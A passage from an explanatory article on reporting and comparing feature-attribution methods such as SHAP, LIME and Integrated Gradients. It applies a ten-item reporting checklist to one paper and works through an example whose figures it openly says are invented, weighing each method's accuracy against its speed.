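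The marks depend on the accuracy measure. LIME becomes competitive if users care about finding the top five features, where it scores 0.915 and AGOP-IxG scores 0.895. The marks also depend on the settings, so a table should include each method at several budgets.

Many users need explanations within a time limit but gain little from getting them sooner. SHAP took about 33 milliseconds per prediction, which is fast enough for a loan officer who opens one application at a time, so the officer should choose a method by its accuracy. A bank that needs to explain a million decisions within an hour would have to rule out SHAP at these settings, because it would take about nine hours. AGOP-IxG would take less than two minutes.

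### What a table must state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. They offer it as a proposal, not as an agreed standard. Applying it to Katakam's paper shows how it works:

| What to report | Katakam's paper |
|---|---|
| Model and the output explained | Neural network; score of the predicted class |
| Features and any changes before display | 20 columns; absolute values that add up to 1 |
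| Baseline | Training means, or 200 records for SHAP |
| Value function or distribution of altered inputs | Only partly stated |
| Path or sampling design | Straight line with 50 steps for Integrated Gradients; 1,000 samples for LIME |
| Axioms that hold and fail | Completeness for Integrated Gradients and SHAP; none for AGOP-IxG |
| Budget, random seeds and uncertainty | Four seeds, with standard deviations |
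| Sanity checks | None |
| Faithfulness and stability | ROAR for faithfulness; no stability measure |
| Known ways the method can fail | General limits of the study, but not of the filter |

Here, a sanity check means replacing the model's weights with random ones, or retraining the model on shuffled labels, and testing whether the attribution changes. If it hardly changes, the attribution can't reveal much about what the model learned.

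Sarpong and Commey's checklist helps readers decide whether two rows are comparable. Before anyone concludes that two methods disagree, they recommend checking that both explain the same output and use the same features, comparing their baselines and value functions, and estimating each method's error with a larger budget.

One of their worked examples needs a small correction because it describes TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference records as having no sampling error. If those records are a sample from a larger training set, the choice of sample adds some error, as it does for DeepSHAP.

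The checklist is for studies that use attributions, and a table that compares methods needs more. No item asks for elapsed time or hardware, or for the reference attribution, which is the source of the main doubts about Katakam's scores. A comparison table should therefore also state:

- the question the attribution is meant to answer, such as which small changes would affect the output or how to divide it among the features
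- the reference attribution, and the evidence that the model behaves as the reference assumes
- every method's settings, including how much tuning each received
- the hardware, batch size, set-up time and time per explanation
- the score of a random attribution, and the best score that a method could realistically reach
- the number of inputs and trained models behind each score, with the uncertainty.

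Suppose a team wants marginal Shapley values for a neural network with 16 features. It can calculate exact values from all 65,536 feature sets and test candidate methods against them on 500 new inputs. The figures here are invented. Each error is the average distance from the exact value, as a share of the largest attribution, and a random attribution has an error of 60%. The times come from running each method on the same GPU, one explanation at a time.

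| Method and budget | Average error (95% interval) | Error exceeded on 5% of inputs | Time per explanation | Set-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised explainer | 4.0% (3.6–4.4) | 15% | 0.001 s | 2 hours |
| Permutation sampling, 500 sets | 3.5% (3.2–3.8) | 9% | 0.12 s | none |
| Paired KernelSHAP, 500 sets | 2.0% (1.8–2.2) | 5% | 0.10 s | none |
| Paired KernelSHAP, 5,000 sets | 0.6% (0.5–0.7) | 1.5% | 1.0 s | none |

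Paired KernelSHAP with 500 sets is more accurate and faster than permutation sampling, so the team can drop permutation sampling. A website that must respond within 0.05 seconds has to use the amortised explainer and accept that one explanation in 20 is off by more than 15%. An auditor with 200 cases should use KernelSHAP with 5,000 sets, which takes under four minutes in total. The amortised explainer saves time over KernelSHAP with 500 sets only after about 73,000 explanations.
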